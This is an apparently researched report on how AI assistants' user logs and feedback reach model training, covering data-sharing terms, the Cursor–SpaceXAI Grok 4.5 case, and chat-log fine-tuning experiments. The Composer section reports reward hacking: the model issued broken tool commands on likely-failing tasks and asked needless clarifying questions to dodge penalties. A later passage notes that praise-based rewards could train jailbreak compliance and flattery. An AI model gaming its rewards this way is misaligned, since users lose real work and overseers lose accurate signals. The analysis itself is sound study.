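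OpenAI excludes Enterprise customers from sharing ordinary traffic and asks everyone else to leave out sensitive, confidential and proprietary information. A careful company can choose to share only the project it uses for testing. OpenAI therefore probably receives a lot of prototypes, repeated test prompts and experiments, and relatively little of the work that banks, law firms and government departments do with its models. Because the tokens are free, some people will also send requests they wouldn't have paid for.

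A student's chatbot may produce thousands of conversations without a single decision that had real consequences, which is a serious gap in data for training judgement. One exception is a small forecasting company with real customers. It has good data and little money, so saving $2,628 might persuade it to share questions that a larger competitor would keep private.

### The owner agrees for everyone

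The person who accepts the offer rarely writes the text the provider receives. At OpenAI, only an organisation's owner can switch sharing on, and the owner confirms having "appropriate permissions" for OpenAI to process and use the data. An analyst in the organisation may never see the setting. The owner also can't fully comply with the request to leave out confidential information, because the owner doesn't know what the analyst will type or which client's documents they will upload.

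When an organisation joins its programme, Anthropic informs every member. Engineers can then stop using Claude Code for sensitive work, but the notice does not reach the organisation's customers, whose data may appear in the files the engineers open.

OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information in its datasets before training, but removing a client's name may not disguise an unusual merger or lawsuit. The owner can switch sharing off at any time, though this can't undo training already done.

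The forecasting company could do better by asking its users directly for consent, as WildChat did. OpenAI lets owners choose which projects to share, so the company could send questions from users who agree through one project and everyone else's through another. Only the shared project would earn free tokens. If a quarter of the traffic came from users who agreed, the company would save $1.80 a day on GPT-5.6 Sol, or $657 a year. A lawyer might charge more than that to draft the consent form.

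## Do forecasting, research and decision-support products pass their users' data on?

Companies that make research and decision-support products generally promise business customers that nobody will train a model on the customers' data. Individual users get weaker promises. Perplexity, an AI search engine, may train its own models on individual subscribers' data unless they opt out. OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors, reserved the right in 2025 to sell data drawn from their questions.

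### Two contracts

The analyst has a contract with the forecasting company, which has its own contract with the provider. The analyst's contract determines what the company may do with the question, the change to 3% and the thumbs-down, including whether it may train a model on them or sell them. The company's contract determines what the provider may do with the text it receives through the API. Either contract could allow the analyst's data to be used to train a general model, so the analyst is protected only if both forbid it.

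The analyst can read the first contract but usually not the second. The provider's standard terms are public, but the company may have negotiated different ones or agreed to share data. Anthropic bans training on business customers' data unless the customer opts in or sends feedback, and the customer here is the forecasting company.

Users looking for the answer can be referred from one company's policies to another's and back. Beaudoin, in *Are my datasets and prompts used to train AI?*, promises that the data-analysis company Plotly will not train on users' datasets or prompts, but adds that Anthropic's terms apply to the prompts. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* refers people who use an app built on Claude back to the app maker's policies. Both statements are accurate, but neither shows whether Plotly has opted in to anything.

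The two contracts can also differ when a product offers a choice of models. MindStudio, a platform for building AI applications, has agreements with most of its providers that prevent training. In *Are the models we choose, setup to use our data to train*, a reply to AIFusionCoven, apparently from MindStudio's staff, lists DeepSeek and Cohere as the exceptions and recommends avoiding their models if this matters. The forecasting company could build its assistant there and truthfully promise never to train on the analyst's questions. If an engineer then switched from Claude to a cheaper DeepSeek model, the promise would still be true, but MindStudio's agreements would no longer prevent the provider from training on the questions. DeepSeek might not train on them, but the analyst would have no way of knowing that the protection had changed, because the assistant would look the same.

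### Independent products

Elicit tells enterprise customers in *Competitive intelligence for science* that it does not train on their data, and that its model providers store none of it and guarantee not to train on it. Elicit repeats the promise about its own training in a copyright FAQ, again only for Enterprise customers. Individual plans have separate terms, according to *Hidden Pages*, an index of Elicit's help articles. Under Elicit's *API Terms of Service* (2026), the company will not train on what individual Pro subscribers submit through the API unless they opt in.

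Customers will find it harder to learn which providers receive their questions. Elicit uses several models, which its API terms do not name, and can change them without advance notice. Its data processing agreement refers customers to a separate web page that lists the outside companies handling their data, and a careful customer would have to keep checking that page.

Elicit also forbids API customers from using its outputs to train or evaluate any AI system. If the forecasting company bought literature searches from Elicit, it could show the results to the analyst but could not add them to its file of test questions. The ban would also apply to a model developer that subscribed in order to learn from Elicit's answers. It does not cover the provider whose model generates those answers, because that provider has its own contract with Elicit.

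Perplexity makes products that use its own models as well as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, according to its listing in Slack's app directory. Gomez writes in *Are third-party model providers training on my data?*, a Perplexity help page from January 2025, that the company's agreements prohibit providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic from training on Perplexity's data. But Perplexity may itself train on data from Free, Pro and Max users unless they opt out, and opting out does not remove data it has already collected. Perplexity also sells an agent called Computer, so better in-house models could plausibly help agents too.

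Perplexity never trains on data from Enterprise customers, and it has zero-retention and no-training agreements with its providers for that data. Its current help page mentions those agreements only for Enterprise, whereas Gomez's earlier promise covered everyone. That promise may still hold, but individual subscribers cannot confirm it from the current page. An organisation that downgrades to an ordinary plan has to turn training off itself.

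A lawsuit accuses Perplexity of embedding tracking software that sent users' conversations to Meta and Google, even in "Incognito" mode, according to Roya News' *AI chatbot accused of leaking users' personal information*. If this is true, people could not have learned of the sharing by reading the contracts. The allegation is unproven and concerns advertising, not training.

OpenEvidence probably has the largest collection of professional questions among these products. More than half of American doctors use it regularly, and they sent it 30 million questions and consultations in May 2026, according to a New York Times article quoted by Currier (2026). OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) allows the company to collect data from doctors' prompts and "sell this data to Licensed Third Parties", as long as it does not disclose personal information. The stated purpose is to help the buyers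 find customers for similar products. Buyers may also use the data for their "business use". A model developer could argue that this includes training, and OpenEvidence could reply that the stated purpose rules it out.

OpenEvidence may have become more restrictive since then. Wyse's *OpenEvidence review*, a third-party guide, reports that the company now says it does not share users' questions or conversations and does not train on protected health information, the legal term for identifiable patient data. OpenEvidence could still train on questions without breaking the training promise if it first removed the details that identify a patient.

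For some users, a third contract also matters. MaineHealth, a hospital group, tells its staff not to enter patient information into OpenEvidence because it has no business associate agreement with the company. US health-privacy law requires this contract when an outside company handles patient data for a hospital. OpenEvidence offers such agreements to individual doctors, but MaineHealth warns in *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* that these do not cover its data, and that it has tried to negotiate its own agreement without success. An analyst who uploads a client's documents could be in the same position as these doctors, since accepting an assistant's terms does not give anyone the right to share somebody else's data.

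The publisher Elsevier promises in its *LeapSpace personal digital subscription terms and conditions* not to train language models on what users ask its academic research assistant or on the answers they receive. Wong says in *Data Protection & Privacy For Uploaded Papers* that Jenni AI, an academic writing assistant, does not use customers' text to train its own models or anyone else's.

### Products made by a provider

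When a model provider makes the assistant itself, the company that holds the logs also trains general models. Only its promise to the user keeps the logs out of training, because there is no second contract between a separate product company and the model provider.

Gemini Notebook (formerly NotebookLM; Google, 2026) answers questions about documents that the user uploads. Google promises in *What happens when you send feedback* not to use this content to "directly train" its foundation models unless the user gives feedback. The word "directly" leaves room for indirect uses, such as studying what people ask.

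If an analyst uploads twenty reports to a personal notebook and gives one answer a thumbs-down, Google may collect the associated prompts, sources and outputs. It also collects any Gemini chats that the notebook draws on, even if the analyst has turned off activity storage in the Gemini app. Work and school accounts are exempt, even when their users give feedback. Any data the notebook passes to the Gemini app is subject to that app's own rules.

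Mistral is less protective of uploaded documents. Mistral AI's *Are my uploaded documents used for training?* says that, on every plan except Enterprise, the company may train by default on documents in a Library, its document store. It mentions a right to opt out on the Free, Pro and Student plans but not on the Team plan.

Stanford University (2025) reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also routinely merge chats with other data, such as search queries and purchases. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six developers' policies, found that all six set out rules for chat data in multiple documents beyond the main privacy policy. A user of a provider's own assistant deals with only one company but may still have to read several policies.

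| Product and plan | Whose models | May an outside provider train? | May the product maker train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit Enterprise | Several companies' | No | No |
| Perplexity Free, Pro, Max | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Perplexity | No, as of January 2025 | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Perplexity Enterprise | The same | No | No |
| Jenni AI | OpenAI and others | No | No |
| Gemini Notebook, personal account | Google | Does not apply | Only after feedback, for direct training |
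| Gemini Notebook, work or school account | Google | Does not apply | No |
| Mistral Library, all plans except Enterprise | Mistral | Does not apply | Yes, by default |

### What these products record that ordinary chats do not

A chat log usually ends before anyone knows whether the answer was right, but the forecasting company's record includes the outcome six months later, along with the model's forecast of 6%, the analyst's correction to 3% and the articles available at the time. With thousands of such records, a developer could work out on which subjects the analysts' corrections improved or worsened the forecasts, and train only on the good corrections. Elicit may once have held similar records, since its *Privacy Policy* (2023) lists "creating, storing, and editing forecasts" among the activities for which it uses personal information.

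AI research assistants can record which sources an expert accepts or rejects. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question under fixed rules, a researcher may screen hundreds of papers and give a reason for each one they exclude. Elicit shows users every step from search to synthesis and lets them intervene along the way. Users can therefore correct a single search or extracted number. Such a correction is more useful for training than a thumbs-down on a finished report because it shows where the mistake is.

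Data from AI medical assistants can also include decisions and what happened next. DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* describes data that includes 37 million minutes of conversation between doctors and patients, the reasoning behind decisions, and insurers' approvals and denials. An approval is a real outcome, but it shows only that the insurer agreed to pay. A model trained to win approvals might get better at writing to insurers without getting better at choosing treatments. The hospital's records are more likely to show whether the patient recovered, but hospitals such as MaineHealth do not want their staff to put those records into OpenEvidence.

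It is often unclear how the contracts classify these signals. Elicit's *Terms of Service for Authorized Users* (2025), which apply to people who use Elicit through an organisation, let the company use "aggregated behavioral and telemetric data" to improve and market its product. Suppose forty researchers exclude the same clinical trial because of its poor design. The total identifies nobody and could count as aggregated behavioural data, but it would also be a good training label for a model that has to weigh evidence. Elicit has published another version of these terms with the same date, which omits that sentence and lets the company use customers' material only to provide the service. An organisation that cares about the difference should ask which version applies.

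AlphaSense, which makes a market-research assistant, also treats customers' documents and queries differently. According to its *Generative AI security*, no model ever trains on the documents customers upload, but the company pools and anonymises their queries after removing any that are unique to one user or firm. Removing these queries protects confidential deals, but they would probably teach a model the most.

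### Licences, documented uses and company sales

A product maker can pass its logs to a model developer without using the API if its contract with users allows this. Model developers buy data. Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists datasets obtained from other businesses among the company's sources, though the company's public training summary does not name any other company's assistant. OpenEvidence's right to sell data does not show that any developer has bought it.

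Researchers have also made documented use of such questions with less commercial secrecy. The Olmo 3 team, for example, used questions from OpenScholar. In medicine, UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes a study that turned 100 doctors' questions into a benchmark after removing identifying details. The doctors had put these questions to a general model during clinical work. The general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than OpenEvidence and another specialist tool on all three of the study's tests. A provider may therefore gain less from a specialist assistant's ordinary questions than their rarity suggests, although the study did not test the value of expert corrections or later outcomes.

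The logs can also pass to a new owner if the company is sold. Elicit's terms for organisations' users let Elicit transfer the contract to a buyer in a merger or acquisition. OpenEvidence's licence to the content doctors submit is perpetual and transferable. Providers reserve similar rights. For example, OpenAI's *Health privacy policy* allows the company to disclose personal data in connection with a business transaction.

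A buyer would normally take over the seller's promises along with its data, but it could then try to change them. Elicit, for example, can make material changes to its API terms on 30 days' notice, and customers who keep using the API accept the new version. It is less clear legally whether a buyer could apply new terms to old logs, particularly where the original contract limited how those logs could be used.

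A zero-retention agreement offers little protection if a model provider buys the company that makes the product. The company usually keeps its own copy of the logs, along with the edits, ratings and outcomes, and the provider would acquire all of these. The coding assistant Cursor has already been sold, and a forecasting company with a few years of resolved questions could be an attractive purchase for the same reason.

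## Has usage data from an assistant product trained a general model?

Yes, in July 2026 SpaceXAI and the coding-assistant company Cursor released Grok 4.5, a general model they had trained together on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data". This is the best-documented case of a commercial assistant's data being used to train a general model, because Cursor had already published detailed accounts of how it trained narrower models on its users' behaviour. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much the data improved Grok, because neither has published a comparison with a version trained without the data.

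### Cursor Tab

Cursor began with a narrow model, Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change to the code and displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a very large record of the suggestions people accept and reject.

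Cursor turned this record into rewards. In a simplified version of its scheme, the model earns 0.75 points when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make only suggestions above that threshold. The real scheme also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. GitHub's Copilot, a competing assistant, had earlier used a separate small model to block suggestions that looked unpromising, whereas Cursor changed the weights of Tab itself.

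The method's calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so Cursor repeatedly released a version, collected people's reactions and updated the weights. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Cursor released a Tab model trained this way. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and people accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and people would accept about 303, so they would see about 30% fewer suggestions they didn't want. This helps people concentrate, but the improvement comes mostly from leaving out unwanted suggestions.

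### Composer and real-time RL

Composer is Cursor's own model for larger coding jobs, in which an agent reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that the company added training on live use because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers, which a simulation can reproduce quite accurately. Training on real use removes the error introduced by simulating users.

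Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version of Composer. Cursor's software converts users' reactions into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

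Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. With the retrained model, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. If the first figure is a relative change, users kept about 1,023 edits for every 1,000 they would have kept before. That is a small gain, though it could add up if Cursor can repeat it many times.

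The same account describes two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer scored well by exploiting a flaw in the rewards. Both came from the way Cursor counted failures.

- Composer sometimes issues an invalid command when it tries to use a tool, such as reading a file. Cursor originally discarded these examples. A failed task earned a negative reward and a discarded one earned nothing, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks that it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.
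- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. When an edit was risky, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but its reward gave the model no reason ever to stop asking. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

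Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. They add that if the reward really captures what users want, a higher score means a better model. But the reward did not always capture this, since Composer learned to issue broken commands and ask needless questions, which users did not want. Cursor's better point is that it can treat each hack as a bug report, although this works only for hacks that somebody notices.

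A forecasting company could not simply copy this method. Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit, whereas the vote on Californian secession takes six months to resolve. By then, the company would have replaced its model almost 900 times if it released a version every five hours. It could reward the model in real time for forecasts that the analyst left unchanged, but not for forecasts that turned out to be accurate. To use the outcomes, it would have to ask the current model the old question and score the new answer. Cursor expects a milder version of this problem as its agents take on longer jobs. It predicts that feedback will arrive less often but be more informative, because users will judge finished work instead of a single edit.

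Composer remained a coding specialist, so up to this point Cursor was training its own narrow models on its own users' data.

### The partnership with SpaceX

SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. On 21 April it announced a partnership with Cursor that gave it the right to buy the company for $60 billion later in the year. If it chose not to, it would pay $10 billion for the joint work (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition*, 2026). Cursor would get to use SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer (Nusca, *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor*, 2026). SpaceX said it aimed to build the best "coding and knowledge work AI" (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion*, 2026), a goal that already went beyond programming.

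When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors in a filing that Cursor's access to developers' data, including their coding requests and design decisions, could help improve models such as Grok. Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*, a June report on the signing of the merger agreement, mentions the filing. Design decisions are the part of a coding log most like data for training judgement, because a programmer choosing between two ways to build something has to weigh drawbacks that may not appear for months.

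By June, the companies had been training a model together for several months, but they did not complete the merger until 14 August. Cursor's usage data therefore went into a model built with another company before that company owned Cursor. People who watch only for acquisitions can miss this kind of use of an assistant's logs.

### Grok 4.5

The new model, Grok 4.5, came out in July. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the Cursor data captured "a wide-range of user interactions with codebases and software tools". It was meant to teach the model from both existing software and the way developers work with agents. Cursor had focused the training data for its previous model, Composer 2.5, on code. For Grok 4.5, it added science and mathematics problems, research papers and other professional work. It describes Grok 4.5 as its first model for more than software engineering, suited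 to data science, finance and legal work.

SpaceXAI also sold access to the model outside Cursor, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Axios' *Scoop* reports that SpaceXAI pitched it more as a tool for coding and agents than as a chatbot. A company with no connection to Cursor could therefore run an autonomous agent on a model that Cursor's users had helped to train, which meets every part of the definition of spillover.

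Cursor may have contributed about as much data to Grok 4.5 as the 5.5 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining run. Most assistants could not supply nearly that much. At a million tokens a day, the forecasting company would need more than 2,700 years to log one trillion. A coding assistant accumulates text much faster because it has many more users and each request can include a lot of surrounding code.

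In a post reproduced by Backlist, Musk wrote that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into supplementary training of a base model called V9-Medium, and that fine-tuning was already under way and RL was due to start within days. If V9-Medium is the base of Grok 4.5, which is likely but unconfirmed, at least some of the data went in before fine-tuning. Logs from a small product are still likely to matter mostly in the later stages of training.

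### How much did the data help?

Cursor and SpaceXAI have not published a comparison that measures the effect of the usage data. To make one, they would have to train two versions of the model, one with the usage data and one with an equal amount of other text, and keep everything else the same. They could use a much smaller model to save money.

Too many other things changed to work out the effect of the usage data from Grok 4.5's test scores. SpaceXAI trained the model on tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. The companies also built a large set of difficult RL environments. Engineers specified each problem and how to check a solution, and groups of AI agents then built the environments. Cursor says some of these would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Any of this could account for better results in finance or law.

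The data was also a mixture. Some of it was code that people had written before they opened Cursor, which may have taught the model little that it could not learn from public code. Records of people correcting an agent are harder to find elsewhere, but Cursor has not said what share of the data they made up.

Cursor accidentally included an old copy of its own source code in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor doesn't know how large the advantage was, so it left that benchmark out of the announcement. It also removed the code from the data for future models. SpaceXAI says it invested in filtering and curating the training data (Constellation Research, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*), but the filters missed this code even though Cursor, one of the model's two developers, had good reason to exclude it.

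Outsiders had little other evidence at the time. *Model Drop*, a newsletter article published the day after the launch, notes that SpaceXAI had not released a model card, which developers usually use to describe a model's training and safety tests. Grok 4.5 was also not yet available in the European Union, which requires a public training summary.

Later versions moved further from programming. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares it with its successor. On a benchmark of legal work, Grok 4.7 scored 19.6%, against 15.8% for Grok 4.6 and 6.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a test of clinical reasoning, it improved from 48.5% to 56.7%, still below Fable 5.1's 62.1%. Targeted training on legal tasks is a more likely explanation for the legal result than data from Cursor's users, since there is no obvious reason why programmers' logs would help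 with legal work and not with clinical reasoning. Grok 4.7 also has a larger base model and had a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours.

The Cursor case therefore shows that spillover happens, but not whether it matters much. The case also involves code, where a program can often check within minutes whether an edit works, so the evidence would be even weaker for an assistant that helps people weigh evidence or make decisions.

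### What Cursor's users had agreed to

Cursor's main protection is a setting called Privacy Mode. When it is on, Cursor promises that neither it nor its model providers will train on a customer's code. Otherwise, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company may train its models on "codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets" and other activity. Cursor's *Privacy and data* says Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and that their administrators can stop members from turning it off. A user in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)* quotes Cursor as saying that more than half of its users have the setting on. If Cursor followed its own rules, the data for Grok 4.5 came from users with it off, who are probably mostly individuals.

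Some Cursor users were happy to contribute their data. In *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, another thread on Cursor's forum, one user says they turned off Privacy Mode hoping to improve future versions of Grok and Composer. Another would do the same for personal projects but not for work, and wishes the setting could be changed for each project.

Whether the others had agreed to let their data train a SpaceXAI model is debatable. The 11 October 2026 version of Cursor's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, rules out training on what users type or receive unless the material is flagged for security review, the user reports it, or the user has "explicitly agreed". Cursor appears to count having Privacy Mode off as agreement. In its February 2026 listing in Slack's app directory, Cursor also said that data from people with Privacy Mode off might be used to improve product features "but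 never for third-party training". SpaceXAI was a separate company when the joint training began. Cursor could reply that Grok 4.5 was not a third party's model because Cursor helped to train it and it was partly Cursor's own. But SpaceXAI sells the model to anyone, so a user who had read the listing might reasonably have expected their data not to be used to train it.

Cursor changed its terms a week after the launch. Until then, it had promised in a footnote not to share data with model providers if the customer's account was created before 15 October 2025. ConductAtlas recorded that the version of 15 July removed the footnote and added SpaceXAI to the list of providers whose retention policies customers should consult. The removal may be less sinister than it looks, because Cursor also deleted the sentence the footnote was attached to, which had allowed it to pass prompts to a provider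 when a user chose that provider's model. But the promise was in force while the companies were training Grok 4.5, and Cursor has not said whether the training data included any from those older accounts.

The terms for Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that Cursor developed and SpaceX's AI unit introduced in August, became less clear over time. That month, a reply to yu-iskw in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, apparently from Cursor's staff, said that Privacy Mode covered Grok Bot and prevented xAI from training on its data. By November, Cursor's answer to the same question on its help page was that Privacy Mode protects code in the editor and that Grok Bot has "its own data flows", which doesn't confirm that Privacy Mode still prevents training on Grok Bot data. People using Grok Bot for confidential work may want to ask for a definite answer.

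Cursor's own staff had concerns about the same product. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor engineers had discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the launch of Grok Bot, while SpaceX was still buying the company. The investigation suggests that people inside Cursor thought confidential data might have reached SpaceX, but it doesn't establish that any did or that anyone trained on it. A privacy setting works only if every system that copies the data applies it, which is harder to guarantee when two companies are building products together.

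### The sale and OpenAI's response

SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced. It paid in shares, at an implied value of $60 billion. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the purchase price under accounting rules as $42.5 billion, with another $23.4 billion in share awards tied to employees' future work. Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue in its first seven weeks under SpaceX. The price is far higher than the value of the free tokens that OpenAI offers for shared traffic, but we can't infer from it what the logs were worth, because SpaceX was also buying a fast-growing business and a team that knew how to train coding models.

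Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, and notes that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them before. Under its contract with Cursor, OpenAI had a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

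OpenAI had an obvious reason to care about training, because once a competitor owns an assistant, every answer OpenAI sells through it could become training material for that competitor. Cursor's users can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a log of a developer working with an agent often contains answers from one of those companies. All three restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones. When Cursor announced Grok 4.5, it did not say whether it had removed other companies' answers from the training data, and OpenAI did not accuse it of leaving them in.

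OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and then reversed its decision. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX and said it included stronger protections on how its models and their outputs can be used. If those protections keep OpenAI's answers out of Grok's training data, they mainly serve OpenAI's interests. They do not stop SpaceX from training on what the developer typed.

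SpaceX had already renamed Cursor "Grok Build" on 30 November. SpaceXAI's own coding agent, which a researcher had caught uploading whole repositories in July, already had that name. After that discovery, Cursor's staff had reassured users on the forum that Grok Build was a separate product from Cursor. That was true at the time, but the rename made the reassurance less useful within five months.

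### GitHub Copilot

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, made a similar change to its terms the same spring. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, published on 25 March 2026, announced that from 24 April GitHub would train its models on Copilot interactions from users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opted out. The Business and Enterprise plans were not affected. The data includes prompts, answers, code snippets, file names, repository structure and feedback, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. People who had opted out under an earlier setting did not need to opt out again.

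As evidence that the data would help, GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, said that training on Microsoft employees' interactions had already led users to accept more of Copilot's suggestions. Like Cursor's results for Tab and Composer, this concerns how programmers respond to a coding assistant and is weak evidence about other abilities.

GitHub has given itself permission to do what Cursor did, but it has not named a general model trained on the data. It can share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers, which would rule out an arrangement like Cursor's partnership with SpaceX before the sale. The data could still be used to train a general model, because Microsoft trains its own.

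## How much do chat logs and user feedback improve a model?

In published experiments, training on chat logs usually improves a small model by a few points on tests of chat quality and instruction-following, and hardly changes its score on tests of knowledge. Training a model to copy the answers in old logs can make it much worse, but training it on what users said about those answers usually helps a little. Many of the experiments also use a stronger model to write new answers or a reward model to choose among them, so it is often hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the users.

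### What users say after an answer

Most of this research uses either WildChat (the ChatGPT conversations that helped to train Olmo 3) or LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations from the website Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena users ask two anonymous models the same question and pick the better answer. They mostly visit the site to test models, so their conversations are shorter and include more trick questions and badly defined tasks.

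Users rarely say they are satisfied. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort user messages in WildChat. About 26.5% were new attempts at an earlier request with some feedback added, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

Praise is also an unreliable sign of a good answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that many of the arena prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and that users praised it for complying. Simply rewarding praise could therefore train a model to comply with harmful requests as well as to flatter users.

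Complaints are more common but hard to detect automatically. Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand, then gave the same task to GPT-4o-mini. It found only 36% of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Any method that collects complaints automatically will therefore miss many and include some messages that aren't complaints.

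### Copying the logged answers

The simplest way to use a chat log is supervised fine-tuning on its answers. This can work if a better model wrote them, but a model that is already better than the one in the logs learns to answer worse.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on conversations from WildFeedback, a labelled subset of WildChat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9% after the training. Some of the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

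Keeping only the answers that users liked does not guarantee that training will improve a model. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called SPIN, which trains a model to prefer the liked answer to its own attempt. After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult questions from WildChat users, had fallen from 48.7 to 37.9. An answer that satisfied someone using an early version of ChatGPT may be worse than what a newer model would write on its own.

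### Rewriting the answer after a complaint

A developer can instead use the complaint to produce a better answer and train on that. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the original answer and the complaint from 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained, and asked for an improved answer to each question. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the improved answers.

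GPT-4o-mini is much stronger than either of these models, so they would probably have improved without any feedback from users. To separate the two effects, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini answer the same questions without seeing the complaints, and answer 20,000 questions chosen at random. These are the results with WildChat data:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
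|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random questions, fresh answers | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Questions that led to complaints, fresh answers | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Questions that led to complaints, answers rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions, each with one follow-up, and an automatic judge scores the answers out of 10. Vicuna and Mistral both did best on it when the rewritten answers took account of the complaint. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, using the complaints did harm. Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Mistral still improved by about 51 points, but it improved by 75 when it learned from fresh answers to random questions. Most of Mistral's gain therefore came from copying a stronger model.

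Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's questions already state clearly what the user wants. If many users complain that their summaries are too short, a model that learns from these complaints will write longer ones, even for someone who asked for only three sentences.

The researchers also tried a cruder method that ignores the content of the complaint and trains the model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones. With WildChat data, Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed and its WildBench score fell slightly. Mistral improved on both tests, but much less than it did from copying GPT-4o-mini.

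Jin and colleagues, from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, had more success without using a stronger model to write the answers. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on answers it had revised in response to users' follow-ups. They kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama regenerate the assistant's replies, to avoid training on OpenAI's output. A reward model compared each revision with the original, and the team discarded revisions that scored lower.

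For requests without a follow-up, the team summarised each user's tastes from their earlier conversations. Llama then wrote 64 answers to each request, and the reward model ranked them using the summary. The resulting model won 77.9% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after a correction for answer length, more than any alternative the team tested. Much of this result came from the reward model, so the figure does not measure what the users contributed.

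The team could not find a public collection of people correcting a model's mathematics, so it simulated one. It added a message to each of 10,000 incorrect solutions, pointing out which step looked wrong without giving the right answer. Training on Llama's corrections raised its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But human annotators had already marked the mistakes, so the simulated users always pointed to an actual mistake. Real users may be wrong when they correct a model, for example when an analyst says that 6% is too high.

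### Building preference pairs from dissatisfaction

Chat logs mostly supply the rejected response in a preference pair. In the WildFeedback data, users express dissatisfaction in about 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%. Wang and colleagues designed their method, DRIFT, around this imbalance.

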